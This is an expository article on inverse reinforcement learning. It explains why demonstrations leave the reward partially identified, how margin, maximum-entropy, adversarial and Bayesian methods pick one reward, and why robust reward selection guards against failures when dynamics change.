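# Robust reward selection in inverse reinforcement learning

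## Why demonstrations leave the reward undetermined

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, a numerical score for what an agent does, from a record of the agent's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Engineers would like to infer rewards from the behaviour of expert drivers or helicopter pilots because writing a reward by hand is hard. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, adds the example of a health economist who has a log of physicians' treatment decisions and wants to infer how the physicians traded off risk and benefit.

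Kalman asked in 1964 whether optimal control policies reveal the coefficients of a cost function, and economists studied similar problems in the 1970s, according to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021). One of the first treatments in machine learning was *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), which characterised all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal.

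Usually, infinitely many reward functions fit the demonstrations. Most methods use an extra rule to choose one, such as the widest margin or the highest entropy. Robust reward selection instead chooses the one whose worst error over all the rewards that fit is smallest. In both cases, much depends on which rewards fit the demonstrations and why.

### Policies, occupancy measures and returns

A Markov decision process is the standard model of a task that unfolds in steps. At step $h$ the agent is in some state $s$ and takes an action $a$. It collects a reward $r_h(s,a)$, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $p_h(s'\mid s,a)$. These probabilities, the dynamics, depend on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state at each step. Suppose the task starts in a fixed state and ends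 after $H$ steps. (Many papers let it run forever and shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma<1$; the results below have close counterparts there.)

The return $J^\pi(r)$ is the total reward that the policy collects on average. To compute it, one needs to know only how often the policy visits each state-action pair. Write $d^\pi_h(s,a)$ for the probability that the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. These numbers together form the policy's occupancy measure, and

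$$J^\pi(r)=\sum_{h,s,a} d^\pi_h(s,a)\,r_h(s,a)=\langle d^\pi, r\rangle .$$

The occupancy measure depends on the policy and the dynamics but not on the reward, so the return is linear in the reward. Doubling every reward doubles every policy's return, and averaging two reward functions gives each policy the average of its returns under the two.

By linearity, policy $\pi$ does at least as well as $\pi'$ exactly when $\langle d^\pi-d^{\pi'},r\rangle\ge 0$. A reward function can be treated as a point with one coordinate for each state, action and step, and the points that satisfy this inequality form a half-space.

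### Behaviour models and feasible sets

In the inverse problem, we have access to the dynamics and the expert's policy $\pi^E$, at least through samples, but not to the target reward $r^\star$. Inferring anything about $r^\star$ requires a behaviour model, which is an assumption about how the expert's actions depend on $r^\star$. The feasible set contains every reward that fits the demonstrations under that model. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) likewise treat every piece of feedback as a constraint that $r^\star$ lies in some set, and intersect the sets when there are several. If the intersection contains more than one reward, $r^\star$ is only partially identifiable.

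The simplest behaviour model takes the expert to be optimal. With $J^*(r)$ for the highest return that any policy achieves under $r$, the feasible set is

$$\{r : J^{\pi^E}(r)=J^*(r)\}.$$

Because return is linear in the reward, this set is an intersection of half-spaces, one for each rival policy. It is therefore convex, so the midpoint between two feasible rewards is also feasible. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) uses a stricter definition, which requires the expert's action to be best in every state, including states the expert never reaches. The definition above, also used in *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025), constrains only the return from the start, so it leaves the reward less constrained where the expert has not been observed.

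People are rarely optimal, so a second model allows a shortfall. Poiani and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, work with demonstrators whose return may fall below the best by up to a declared amount. With a suboptimality tolerance $t$ the feasible set becomes

$$\{r : J^*(r)-J^{\pi^E}(r)\le t\},$$

which contains the previous set and grows with $t$. Lazzati and colleagues also consider a lower limit on the shortfall, for an expert known to make mistakes of at least a certain size.

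In the third model, the expert maximises the return plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of the policy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. This entropy-regularised policy plays each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q_h(s,a)/\lambda)$, where $Q_h(s,a)$ is the immediate reward plus the expected value of everything that follows. Better actions are more likely, but every action has some chance of being played. Economists derive the same formula by assuming that the agent always takes the best option, but that each option's value includes a private random shock. Kang proves that the two models produce identical data when the shocks are suitably scaled.

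For two of these models there is a formula that generates the whole feasible set. When the expert is optimal, Metelli and colleagues show that a reward fits if and only if it has the form

$$r_h(s,a)=V_h(s)-\mathbb{E}[V_{h+1}(s')]-G_h(s,a).$$

Here $V$ is any function of state and step that is zero after the last step, and $G$ is a non-negative gap that vanishes for the actions the expert plays. (The reward must also stay within whatever bounds the problem sets.) For the entropy-regularised expert Cao and colleagues obtain

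$$r_h(s,a)=V_h(s)-\mathbb{E}[V_{h+1}(s')]+\lambda\log\pi^E_h(a\mid s).$$

The first two terms are the same in both formulas. In the entropy-regularised case, the frequencies of the expert's actions determine the last term, so only $V$ remains free. In the optimal case the gaps are also free, because the behaviour of an expert who never errs shows that the other actions are no better, but not how much worse they are.

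### One state, three actions

Take a task with a single state and a single decision among three actions, with rewards $r_1,r_2,r_3$ between 0 and 1. A policy that plays the actions with probabilities $q_1,q_2,q_3$ has exactly these numbers as its occupancy measure, and its return is $q_1r_1+q_2r_2+q_3r_3$. The expert always plays the first action. If the expert is optimal, the demonstrations amount to

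$$r_1\ge r_2,\qquad r_1\ge r_3 .$$

These two inequalities are the whole of the evidence. Each action has the highest reward in a third of the cube of possible rewards, so the feasible set fills a third of the cube. The other behaviour models give different sets:

| Behaviour model | Observed play | Feasible rewards | Share of the cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | always action 1 | $r_1\ge r_2$ and $r_1\ge r_3$ | 33% |
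| Near-optimal, $t=0.1$ | always action 1 | $r_1\ge r_2-0.1$ and $r_1\ge r_3-0.1$ | 43% |
| Entropy-regularised, $\lambda=0.1$ | 80%, 10%, 10% | $r_1-r_2=r_1-r_3=0.208$ | a line segment |

The last row needs different data because an entropy-regularised expert never plays one action all the time. The first action is eight times as frequent as each of the others, which gives $0.1\times\log 8 = 0.208$.

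The constant reward $(0.5,0.5,0.5)$ satisfies both inequalities of the optimal model. Every action is optimal under this reward, so an expert indifferent between the actions could have produced these demonstrations. The reward also satisfies the near-optimal condition for any tolerance. A positive lower limit on the shortfall would exclude it, because the shortfall under a constant reward is always zero. The entropy-regularised model would also exclude it, because an indifferent expert under that model would play each action a third of the time.

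Multiplying the reward $(0.6,0.3,0.2)$ by 1.5 gives $(0.9,0.45,0.3)$, and the first action is still best. An optimal expert behaves identically under both, so the demonstrations carry no information about the scale. Scale does matter in the other two models. Doubling the rewards of the entropy-regularised expert in the table would raise the frequency of the first action from 80% to 97%. In the model with a tolerance, the tolerance is meaningful only relative to a known range of rewards. With a tolerance of 0.1, the reward $(0,1,1)$ is infeasible, but the same preferences shrunk tenfold, $(0,0.1,0.1)$, are feasible, even though they still make the expert's only action the worst of the three.

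Adding 0.1 to all three rewards also changes nothing. Potential shaping, introduced in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), extends this invariance to tasks with several states. It assigns each state $s$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, with zero for the end of the task, and adds $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for every move from $s$ to $s'$. Along any complete path, the intermediate potentials cancel, so the additions sum to $-\Phi(s_1)$, where $s_1$ is the starting state. Every policy's return shifts by this amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. With one state and one decision, shaping reduces to adding a constant.

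A slightly larger task illustrates shaping. A hall has two doors, with door A leading to room X and door B to room Y. One reward function gives a point for being in room X. Another gives a point for opening door A and nothing for being in either room. The second is a shaped version of the first, with $\Phi(X)=1$ and zero elsewhere. Both give a return of 1 for door A and 0 for door B, so an expert of any of the three kinds acts the same way under both. The doors are close to the smallest example of what Cao and colleagues describe as the fundamental difficulty of the inverse problem, which is separating immediate rewards from future ones.

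An optimal expert's demonstrations leave more ambiguity about the reward than scaling and shaping account for. In the three-action task, the rewards $(1,0.9,0)$ and $(1,0,0.9)$ are both feasible, but no combination of scaling and shaping turns one into the other.

### What more demonstrations can settle

An analyst who works from data faces two kinds of uncertainty. The first is estimation error, because the analyst has to estimate the policy and the dynamics from a finite number of actions and transitions, for instance by counting how often the expert takes each action in each state. If the expert takes the first of the three actions in all 100 observations, the other two could still have a combined true frequency of up to about 3% at the 95% confidence level. With 10,000 such observations, that limit falls to about 0.03%.

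For entropy-regularised experts and rewards linear in known features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two errors fall in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrated trajectories. The first is the divergence between the expert's and the learner's trajectories, and the second is the squared error in the reward's parameters. But the parameter error weights each direction by the curvature of the learning objective, so a direction in which the objective is flat adds nothing to the error, no matter how wrong the estimate is along it.

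Potential shaping produces such flat directions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives a short proof that shaping leaves the probabilities of an entropy-regularised policy unchanged, and therefore the likelihood of any data set. A likelihood method thus cannot distinguish two rewards that differ only by shaping, however much data it has. The finite-sample guarantees in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore bound the distance to one member of the feasible set, selected by a least-squares convention. That member may be far from the target.

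This is partial identifiability, the second kind of uncertainty, and it would remain even if the analyst knew the expert's policy perfectly. For tasks without a time limit, Cao and colleagues measure it by counting how many dimensions of the reward the policy leaves free. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so an entropy-regularised policy gives $n(k-1)$ independent constraints, which leaves $n$ dimensions free, one per state. In a task with 100 states and four actions, perfect knowledge of the policy fixes 300 of the reward's 400 dimensions. An optimal expert's policy usually fixes fewer, because inequalities narrow the set of compatible rewards without lowering its dimension. In the three-action task, more demonstrations make the two inequalities more certain but do not show whether $r_2$ exceeds $r_3$.

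### When the ambiguity does harm

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the learned reward will be used. The easy case is copying the expert in the environment where the demonstrations took place. An optimal expert's policy is optimal under every feasible reward, so a perfect copy has no regret (the gap between the best possible return and the policy's return), whichever one is the target. A copy of a near-optimal expert has a regret of at most $t$.

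Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built an algorithm on this fact. They assume a reward $w\cdot\phi(s)$, a weighted sum of $k$ known features of the state with unknown weights $w$. By linearity the return is $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ is the discounted total of each feature that policy $\pi$ accumulates on average. A learner whose totals lie within $\epsilon$ of the expert's has a return within $\epsilon$ of the expert's for every weight vector of size at most one. It never has to find out which weights are right. They also show that

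$$m\ \ge\ \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations are enough for the learner's return to fall no more than $\epsilon$ below the expert's, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The bound depends on the number of features and not on the number of states.

Copying the expert's policy is safer than picking a feasible reward and planning with it, even in the same environment. Under the constant reward $(0.5,0.5,0.5)$, every action is optimal, so a planner could play the third action. The positive result in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem with a stronger behaviour model, in which the expert plays every optimal action some of the time. An expert who only ever plays the first action must then strictly prefer it. This rules out the constant reward,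 and planning with any remaining reward leads to the first action.

This becomes a problem when the dynamics change. Suppose someone rewires the building so that door A leads to room Y and door B to room X. If the target reward is for being in room X, the right policy is now to open door B. A learner that has chosen the reward for opening door A will keep opening it and receive none of the target reward, even though its chosen reward fitted the demonstrations perfectly. Economists call a version of this problem the Lucas critique. A pattern that fits behaviour under one policy regime may fail to predict it under another, which Cao and colleagues cite as a reason to want the agents' actual rewards.

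Skalse and colleagues prove a much stronger version for rewards that may depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. A reward of 0 in both states has the same average as a reward of $+100$ in one and $-100$ in the other, so the expert's behaviour cannot distinguish them. If the action always leads to the first state in the new environment, the two rewards differ by 100. They prove that wherever the dynamics change, for any value we choose, some reward that fits the old behaviour has that expected value under the new dynamics. This leaves no guarantee for transfer, but the construction requires rewards that vary with the next state, so it does not apply to rewards of the form $r(s,a)$. The milder problem remains for rewards of that form, as the doors example shows.

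A new constraint can cause similar harm even if the dynamics stay the same. If a safety rule forbids the first of the three actions, the agent has to choose between the other two, and the demonstrations contain no comparison between them. If it picks the second action when the target is $(1,0,1)$, it loses a full point, the most the reward range allows.

All feasible rewards make the expert's policy optimal, but even in the same environment they differ in the performance they assign to other policies, as *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) points out. The second action's value minus the third's can be anywhere from $-1$ to $1$, the same range as before any demonstrations. The first action's value minus the second's can be anywhere from $0$ to $1$.

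Skalse and colleagues offer a general test for such cases. An application tolerates the ambiguity if all rewards that fit the data lead to the same output. Copying an optimal expert passes this test, and both questions about the three actions fail it. Lazzati and Metelli object that the test can be hard to carry out and gives only a pass or fail. An application whose feasible answers differed by 0.01 would fail, as would one whose answers differed by 2, although in the first case almost any feasible answer would be good enough.

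## How standard methods settle on one reward

An application needs a single reward even when many of the feasible ones would work poorly for it, and most algorithms return just one. According to Lazzati and Metelli, the majority of methods pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and treat it as the target. The choice is arbitrary in that nothing ties it to the application. The methods' objectives do favour some rewards over others and come with their own guarantees.

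### The widest margin

In 2000, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* turned the optimality of an expert's policy into a set of linear inequalities. Put a reward $R(s)$ on each state, and call the expert's action $a_1$ in every state. The policy is optimal if, for every other action $a$,

$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0 .$$

Here $P_a$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$, and $(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ is the value of following the expert from each state. The inequality means that departing once from the expert's action, in any state, does not increase the value. A linear program can search for such an $R$, but $R=0$ is a solution for any expert (Brown University lecture slides, 2024).

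Ng and Russell therefore gave the program an objective to maximise. It sums, over the states, the gap in value between the expert's action and the next-best one, then subtracts a penalty $c\sum_s|R(s)|$. The penalty pushes the reward to zero in all but a few states, and a larger $c$ gives a simpler reward. Both parts of the objective are heuristics, and Ng and Russell accepted that others might be as useful, according to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

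In the three-action task, with rewards between 0 and 1, the objective is $r_1-\max(r_2,r_3)-c(r_1+r_2+r_3)$. It is maximized at $(1,0,0)$ for any $c$ below 1 and at $(0,0,0)$ for any $c$ above 1. The demonstrations establish only that $r_1\ge r_2$ and $r_1\ge r_3$. The equality $r_2=r_3$ comes entirely from the objective, so it is not evidence that the expert is indifferent between the second and third actions.

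Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, replaced the fixed reward range with a preference for small weights. The reward is a weighted sum of features with totals $\mu(\pi)$, as in Abbeel and Ng's method. Oh, in the lecture slides *Robot Learning*, sets out the optimisation problem, which for a single demonstrated policy comes to

$$\min_{w,\,\xi\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\|w\|^2+\eta\,\xi\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot\mu(\pi^E)\ \ge\ w\cdot\mu(\pi)+\ell(\pi)-\xi\ \text{ for every }\pi .$$

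The term $\ell(\pi)$ measures how far $\pi$ departs from the demonstration, so the required margin is larger for policies that differ more. The slack $\xi$ allows violations, with a penalty weighted by $\eta$. Because the squared norm is strictly convex, the optimal weight vector is unique. If $\ell$ is 1 for the second and third actions and $\eta$ is large, the solution to the three-action task is $(\tfrac23,-\tfrac13,-\tfrac13)$, which is Ng and Russell's answer with $\tfrac13$ subtracted from each entry.

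A positive margin rules out the constant reward. Planning with the chosen reward in the original environment then reproduces the expert's behaviour, which an arbitrary feasible reward does not ensure. This guarantee requires a reward that makes the demonstrations strictly better than every alternative. No such reward exists for an expert who plays three actions 80%, 10% and 10% of the time, because this mixture is optimal only when all three rewards are equal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered this a serious drawback, since people's behaviour is often imperfect and a planning model often omits part of what they respond to.

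### Maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues went back to Abbeel and Ng's idea of matching the expert's feature totals, which secures the expert's return under any weights. Many mixtures of policies match the same totals, however, and Abbeel and Ng had no rule for choosing among them. The 2008 method takes the distribution over paths with the highest entropy. When actions have certain outcomes, this distribution is

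$$P(\zeta)=\frac{\exp(\theta\cdot f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $f_\zeta$ is the feature total of path $\zeta$ and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Two paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by $e$.

The reward weights $\theta$ are the Lagrange multipliers on the feature constraints. Maximising entropy under those constraints gives the same $\theta$ as maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations. The gradient of the log-likelihood is the expert's feature total minus the model's. At the optimum the gradient is zero, so the totals match.

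Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on GPS traces of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. On 7,403 held-out trips, the most likely route under the model shared an average of 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route. Maximum margin planning reached 75.3%, and a rule that picks the fastest route reached 72.4%. The trips had different destinations, so one set of weights had to work for many slightly different planning problems. The results are some evidence that the weights transfer between such problems, although the roads stayed the same.

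The 2008 model handles random transitions only approximately. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected this by measuring the entropy of each action given only what the agent has seen so far. An agent on an icy road chooses how to steer before finding out whether the car skids, and a model that conditions on the skid would credit the agent with foresight. Maximising this causal entropy subject to the feature constraints gives a recursion that runs backwards from the last step:

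$$Q_h(s,a)=\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[V_{h+1}(s')],\qquad V_h(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q_h(s,a)},\qquad \pi_h(a\mid s)=e^{Q_h(s,a)-V_h(s)} .$$

This is the entropy-regularised behaviour model with $\lambda=1$, which thus also follows from a rule for choosing among predictions.

The 2010 paper directly compares the maximum-entropy approach with the margin approach. Ziebart and colleagues took an optimal controller for hovering a simulated helicopter, added noise to its actions, and recorded five flights of 100 steps. Maximum margin planning did badly on these flights because no cost function has an optimal trajectory with the demonstrated features. The optimal controller for the maximum-entropy cost did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost, and often better. The theory guarantees this for quadratic costs, which were used here.

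### The worst-case log-loss guarantee

The 2010 paper also proves that maximum causal entropy is a robust choice of a certain kind. Suppose a predictor has to announce probabilities $\hat\pi_h(a\mid s)$ before each action, and pays $-\log\hat\pi_h(a_h\mid s_h)$ for the action that occurs. This is the log-loss. The predictor knows the dynamics and the expert's average feature total $\hat\mu$. Any policy with that total could be the expert's, so the predictor's worst-case loss is

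$$\max_{\pi:\ \mu(\pi)=\hat\mu}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_h\log\hat\pi_h(a_h\mid s_h)\Big].$$

Take the maximum-entropy policy $\pi_\theta$ as the prediction. By the recursion above,

$$\log\pi_{\theta,h}(a\mid s)=\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[V_{h+1}(s')]-V_h(s).$$

Now add this up along the path and average over the paths of some policy $\pi$ that matches the features. Each $V_{h+1}$ appears once with a plus sign, at step $h$, and once with a minus sign, at step $h+1$. Everything cancels except the value of the starting state, and the expected loss is

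$$V_1(s_1)-\theta\cdot\hat\mu .$$

The expected loss no longer depends on the policy $\pi$, so the prediction $\pi_\theta$ has the same expected loss against every behaviour that matches the features. One such behaviour is $\pi_\theta$ itself, and the loss against it is by definition the causal entropy $\mathcal H(\pi_\theta)$.

For any other predictor $\hat\pi$, the worst-case loss is at least its loss when the actions come from $\pi_\theta$, which is $\mathcal H(\pi_\theta)$ plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $\pi_\theta$ to $\hat\pi$. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is never negative, so no predictor has a worst-case loss below $\mathcal H(\pi_\theta)$, and only $\pi_\theta$ attains it. The argument requires that some policy achieves the observed totals and gives every action some probability.

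In the three-action task, suppose the only feature records whether the expert plays the first action, and the expert does so 80% of the time. The maximum-entropy prediction is $(0.8,0.1,0.1)$, which has an expected loss of 0.64 however the expert divides the remaining 20%. The prediction $(0.8,0.15,0.05)$ has an expected loss of 0.56 if the remainder all goes to the second action, but 0.78 if it all goes to the third.

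The worst case here is over behaviours with the same feature totals, and the loss measures prediction error in the original environment. The guarantee doesn't cover regret after planning with $\theta$ in a different environment. It also depends on the features. In the example, the second and third actions get the same learned reward because the analyst supplied no feature that separates them.

### What "min-max" minimises

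Researchers often write entropy-regularised inverse reinforcement learning as a game between a reward and a policy. With $\mathcal R$ for the class of rewards under consideration, the objective is

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\ \max_\pi\ \big\{J^\pi(r)-J^{\pi^E}(r)+\lambda\mathcal H(\pi)\big\}.$$

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call this min-max inverse reinforcement learning and identify it as the basis of both maximum causal entropy and adversarial imitation. The name suggests protection against a bad reward, but the maximum is over policies. For a given reward, it measures how far the expert falls short of the best regularised return. The minimum then picks the reward that makes the expert look best. A robust choice $x$ would instead solve

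$$\min_x\ \max_{r\ \text{feasible}}\ \mathcal L(r,x),$$

where $\mathcal L(r,x)$ is the loss in the application if $r$ is the target. Here the maximum is over rewards, and the reward that counts is the one that makes $x$ look worst.

If the expert is entropy-regularised, every feasible reward in $\mathcal R$ attains the first minimum. For the expert who plays 80%, 10% and 10% with $\lambda=0.1$, the rewards $(0.208,0,0)$ and $(1,0.792,0.792)$ both give an objective of 0.064. Without the entropy term, a constant reward gives an objective of zero, the lowest possible value. The game therefore identifies the feasible set, but some other criterion must select a reward from it.

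The game's policy is robust in one sense. Under suitable conditions on $\mathcal R$, the order of play does not affect the value, so the policy also solves the problem of doing well, up to the entropy term, against the worst reward in $\mathcal R$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use this to bound how far the learner falls short of the expert under any test reward in the class. Lazzati and Metelli likewise count many imitation algorithms as robust. In both cases, the robustness guarantee covers the policy in the original environment and does not extend to the accompanying reward.

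Summing the log-probabilities along a path, as in the log-loss proof, shows that with unlimited data the min-max objective equals $\lambda$ times the average negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions. With finite data, the two are still equal if transitions are deterministic. If transitions are random, some terms may not cancel and the two can differ, because the states the expert happened to reach may be better or worse than average.

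The residue makes the likelihood objective non-convex in general, and it is unclear whether any method can optimise it efficiently when transitions are random. Min-max doesn't have this problem. For any fixed policy, the expression in braces is linear in the reward, and a maximum of linear functions is convex, so every local minimum over a convex class of rewards is a global minimum.

The $1/n$ rates for linear rewards rely on convexity. Earlier bounds on the excess risk fell as $1/\sqrt n$, so shrinking the bound tenfold took a hundred times as many trajectories, compared with ten times as many at the new rate. When transitions are deterministic and the model is correct, the squared parameter error, weighted by the curvature of the objective, averages about $\lambda d/n$ for $d$ reward parameters in large samples. With ten parameters, $\lambda=0.1$ and 1,000 trajectories, that is 0.001.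 Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a lower bound of the same order, so no estimator can improve on the rate by more than a constant factor.

The sharp bounds apply only once $n$ passes a threshold, and the threshold grows as the objective gets flatter in its flattest direction. The analysis has to leave out any direction that is completely flat, such as one caused by reward shaping.

### Adversarial methods

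Large problems call for neural networks, and in the 2010s researchers reformulated the game as one between the learner and a classifier. Kang works through the objectives of the main methods. In generative adversarial imitation learning, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, a classifier $D(s,a)$ estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert, and the learner changes its policy to make its pairs harder to distinguish from the expert's. When the classifier is optimal, the objective is, up to constants, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures. If this divergence is zero, the learner visits every state-action pair as often as the expert does.

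One might hope to keep the classifier as a reward. Its log-odds at the optimum are

$$\log\frac{D(s,a)}{1-D(s,a)}=\log\frac{d^{\pi^E}(s,a)}{d^{\pi}(s,a)},$$

which compares two visiting frequencies. Once the learner matches the expert perfectly, the ratio is one and the log-odds are zero everywhere. Perfect imitation thus leaves a constant reward, which is no use for planning in any environment.

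Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, introduced by Fu and colleagues in 2017, builds potential shaping into the classifier to get around this. The classifier uses a score

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s),\qquad D=\frac{e^{f}}{e^{f}+\pi(a\mid s)},$$

in the hope that $g$ will capture the reward and $h$ will absorb the shaping. When the learner has matched the expert and $D=\tfrac12$ everywhere, the score equals $\log\pi^E(a\mid s)$. As Kang observes, this is the same information that one gets by counting the expert's actions.

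Separating $g$ from $h$ takes further assumptions. Kang shows that $g$ equals the target reward up to a constant if the reward depends only on the state, the transitions are deterministic, the states are sufficiently connected and covered, and training reaches the exact equilibrium. If $g$ may also depend on the action, the full shaping ambiguity returns. It also returns if the transitions are random, unless the dynamics satisfy a further condition that the algorithm cannot enforce. The equilibrium is hard to reach as well, since adversarial training can oscillate or converge to the wrong solution.

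IQ-Learn, published by Garg and colleagues in 2021, avoids adversarial training. It fits $Q$ directly, then computes the reward as $Q(s,a)$ minus the discounted expected value of the next state. Adding any function of the state to $Q$ doesn't change the part of the objective that measures fit. A penalty on the size of the reward therefore selects among the equally good fits, and Kang describes this selection as an effect of the penalty, not as identification of the target.

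### Priors and least squares

Bayesian methods make that preference explicit. They multiply a prior distribution over rewards by the likelihood of the demonstrations, and the simplest version reports the reward with the highest posterior probability rather than averaging over the posterior. If two rewards give the same likelihood for any demonstrations, the ratio of their posterior probabilities equals the ratio of their priors, however much data is collected.

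For the expert who plays the three actions 80%, 10% and 10% of the time, the likelihood fixes $r_1-r_2=r_1-r_3=0.208$ but not the overall level of the rewards. Given unlimited data, a Gaussian prior with mean zero and equal variance for each reward selects $(0.139,-0.069,-0.069)$. Under a uniform prior on the cube, all the rewards on a line segment tie for most probable.

The choice of likelihood also matters. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method (2007) assumes that the expert picks each action with probability proportional to $\exp Q^*(s,a)$, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch of road. This action-based model gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, while maximum entropy gives each route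 a third. In the taxi test, the action-based model matched 77.3% of the distance, slightly less than maximum entropy.

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, from December 2025, selects a reward by convention instead of using a prior. For an entropy-regularised expert with no time limit, every compatible reward $R_f$ is $\lambda\log\pi^E$ plus shaping by some function $f$ of the state. The canonical reward is the $R_f$ with the smallest mean square, averaged over the states and actions that the expert visits in the long run. It is unique because any change in $f$ changes the reward by at least $1-\gamma$ times as much in the same mean-square sense. The method thus projects $\lambda\log\pi^E$ onto the rewards that contain no shaping.

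An analyst can therefore estimate the expert's policy by maximum likelihood and project the result. The projection cannot increase the policy error, so with a correctly specified policy class of fixed complexity, the squared error in the canonical reward falls roughly as $1/N$ in the number of observed steps, up to logarithmic factors. For the expert in the three-action task, the canonical reward is $(0.042,-0.166,-0.166)$. The reward selected with the prior has different values but the same differences between actions, so the two are interchangeable for choosing among the three actions. With several states, the two rewards can differ by shaping that matters in other environments.

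The convention makes "the reward" well defined as an estimation target, which is useful for statistics and for comparing studies. But it is no reason to think that the expert's own reward has the smallest mean square.

### Perfect imitation, failed transfer

The two-door example shows how much the tie-breaker can matter. Suppose the target reward is one point for being in room X, and the expert is entropy-regularised with $\lambda=0.25$. Door A leads to room X, and the expert opens it 98.2% of the time.

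In this building, opening door A and reaching room X always occur together. A reward that gives $t$ points for opening door A and $1-t$ points for reaching room X makes door A worth one point more than door B, whatever $t$ is. Every such reward reproduces the expert's 98.2% exactly and has the same likelihood and min-max objective.

After the rewiring that swaps the two rooms, door A is worth $t$ under the learned reward and door B is worth $1-t$. An entropy-regularised planner with the same $\lambda$ opens door B with probability

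$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\big((2t-1)/0.25\big)},$$

and this probability is also its return under the target.

| Rule for splitting the credit | $t$ | Match to the expert before | Target return after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards on states only | 0 | exact | 0.982 |
| Bell-shaped prior, or least squares without discounting | 0.5 | exact | 0.500 |
| Rewards on doors only | 1 | exact | 0.018 |

The prior and the least-squares rule split the reward evenly because two small rewards have a smaller sum of squares than one large one. Maximum margin planning with separate features for doors and rooms does the same. The planner is then indifferent between the doors and ends up in the right room half the time. The state-only rule, which both Ng and Russell's program and the identifiable form of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning use, gets the right answer here because the true reward depends only on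 the state. If the target were a point for opening door A, the same rule would send the planner to door B 98.2% of the time, for a return of 0.018.

The general reason is that shaping is harmless only under the dynamics for which it was computed. Suppose the learned reward is the target plus $\mathbb{E}_p[\Phi(s')]-\Phi(s)$, where $p$ stands for the old dynamics. Under new dynamics $p'$, this equals the target, plus shaping that is harmless under $p'$, plus

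$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[\Phi(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{p'}[\Phi(s')].$$

The last term acts as a spurious reward for taking actions whose outcomes have changed. It is zero where the dynamics stay the same, so it does not show up in tests in the original environment. When the learner has chosen the reward for opening door A, the term adds one point to door A and subtracts one from door B, which is enough to reverse the right decision.

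Lazzati and Metelli also criticize every method in the table for returning a reward without estimating the loss it could cause under the target. An analyst cannot tell from an exact match to the expert whether the return after the rewiring will be 0.982 or 0.018.

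## The robust choice and its worst-case error

An analyst can calculate a policy's worst possible loss in the rewired building before anyone opens a door. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, each feasible reward makes door A worth $t$ and door B worth $1-t$, up to a constant, for some $t$ between 0 and 1. A policy that opens door A with probability $q$ loses $q$ points if $t=0$ and $1-q$ points if $t=1$. Its worst loss is the larger of these two, since values of $t$ in between lead to smaller losses. This worst loss is smallest, at half a point, only when the policy chooses a door by tossing a fair coin.

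The coin toss is the robust choice for this problem, and its worst-case loss is half a point. Lazzati and Metelli's framework produces both together.

### Feedback and applications

Lazzati and Metelli separate what the analyst knows about the target reward from what the analyst wants to do with it. The knowledge comes as feedback, meaning any statement that confines the target reward to some set. Demonstrations are one kind of feedback. If a person declares one path through the environment no better than another, the set is a half-space. If the person compares the two paths many times and makes mistakes at a rate that depends on the gap in return, the frequency of each answer determines the size of that gap. Lazzati and Metelli also introduce comparisons of whole policies. For example, someone might watch recordings of two other people driving and judge who drives better. A statement such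 as "this action is worth 80% of that path" also qualifies as feedback.

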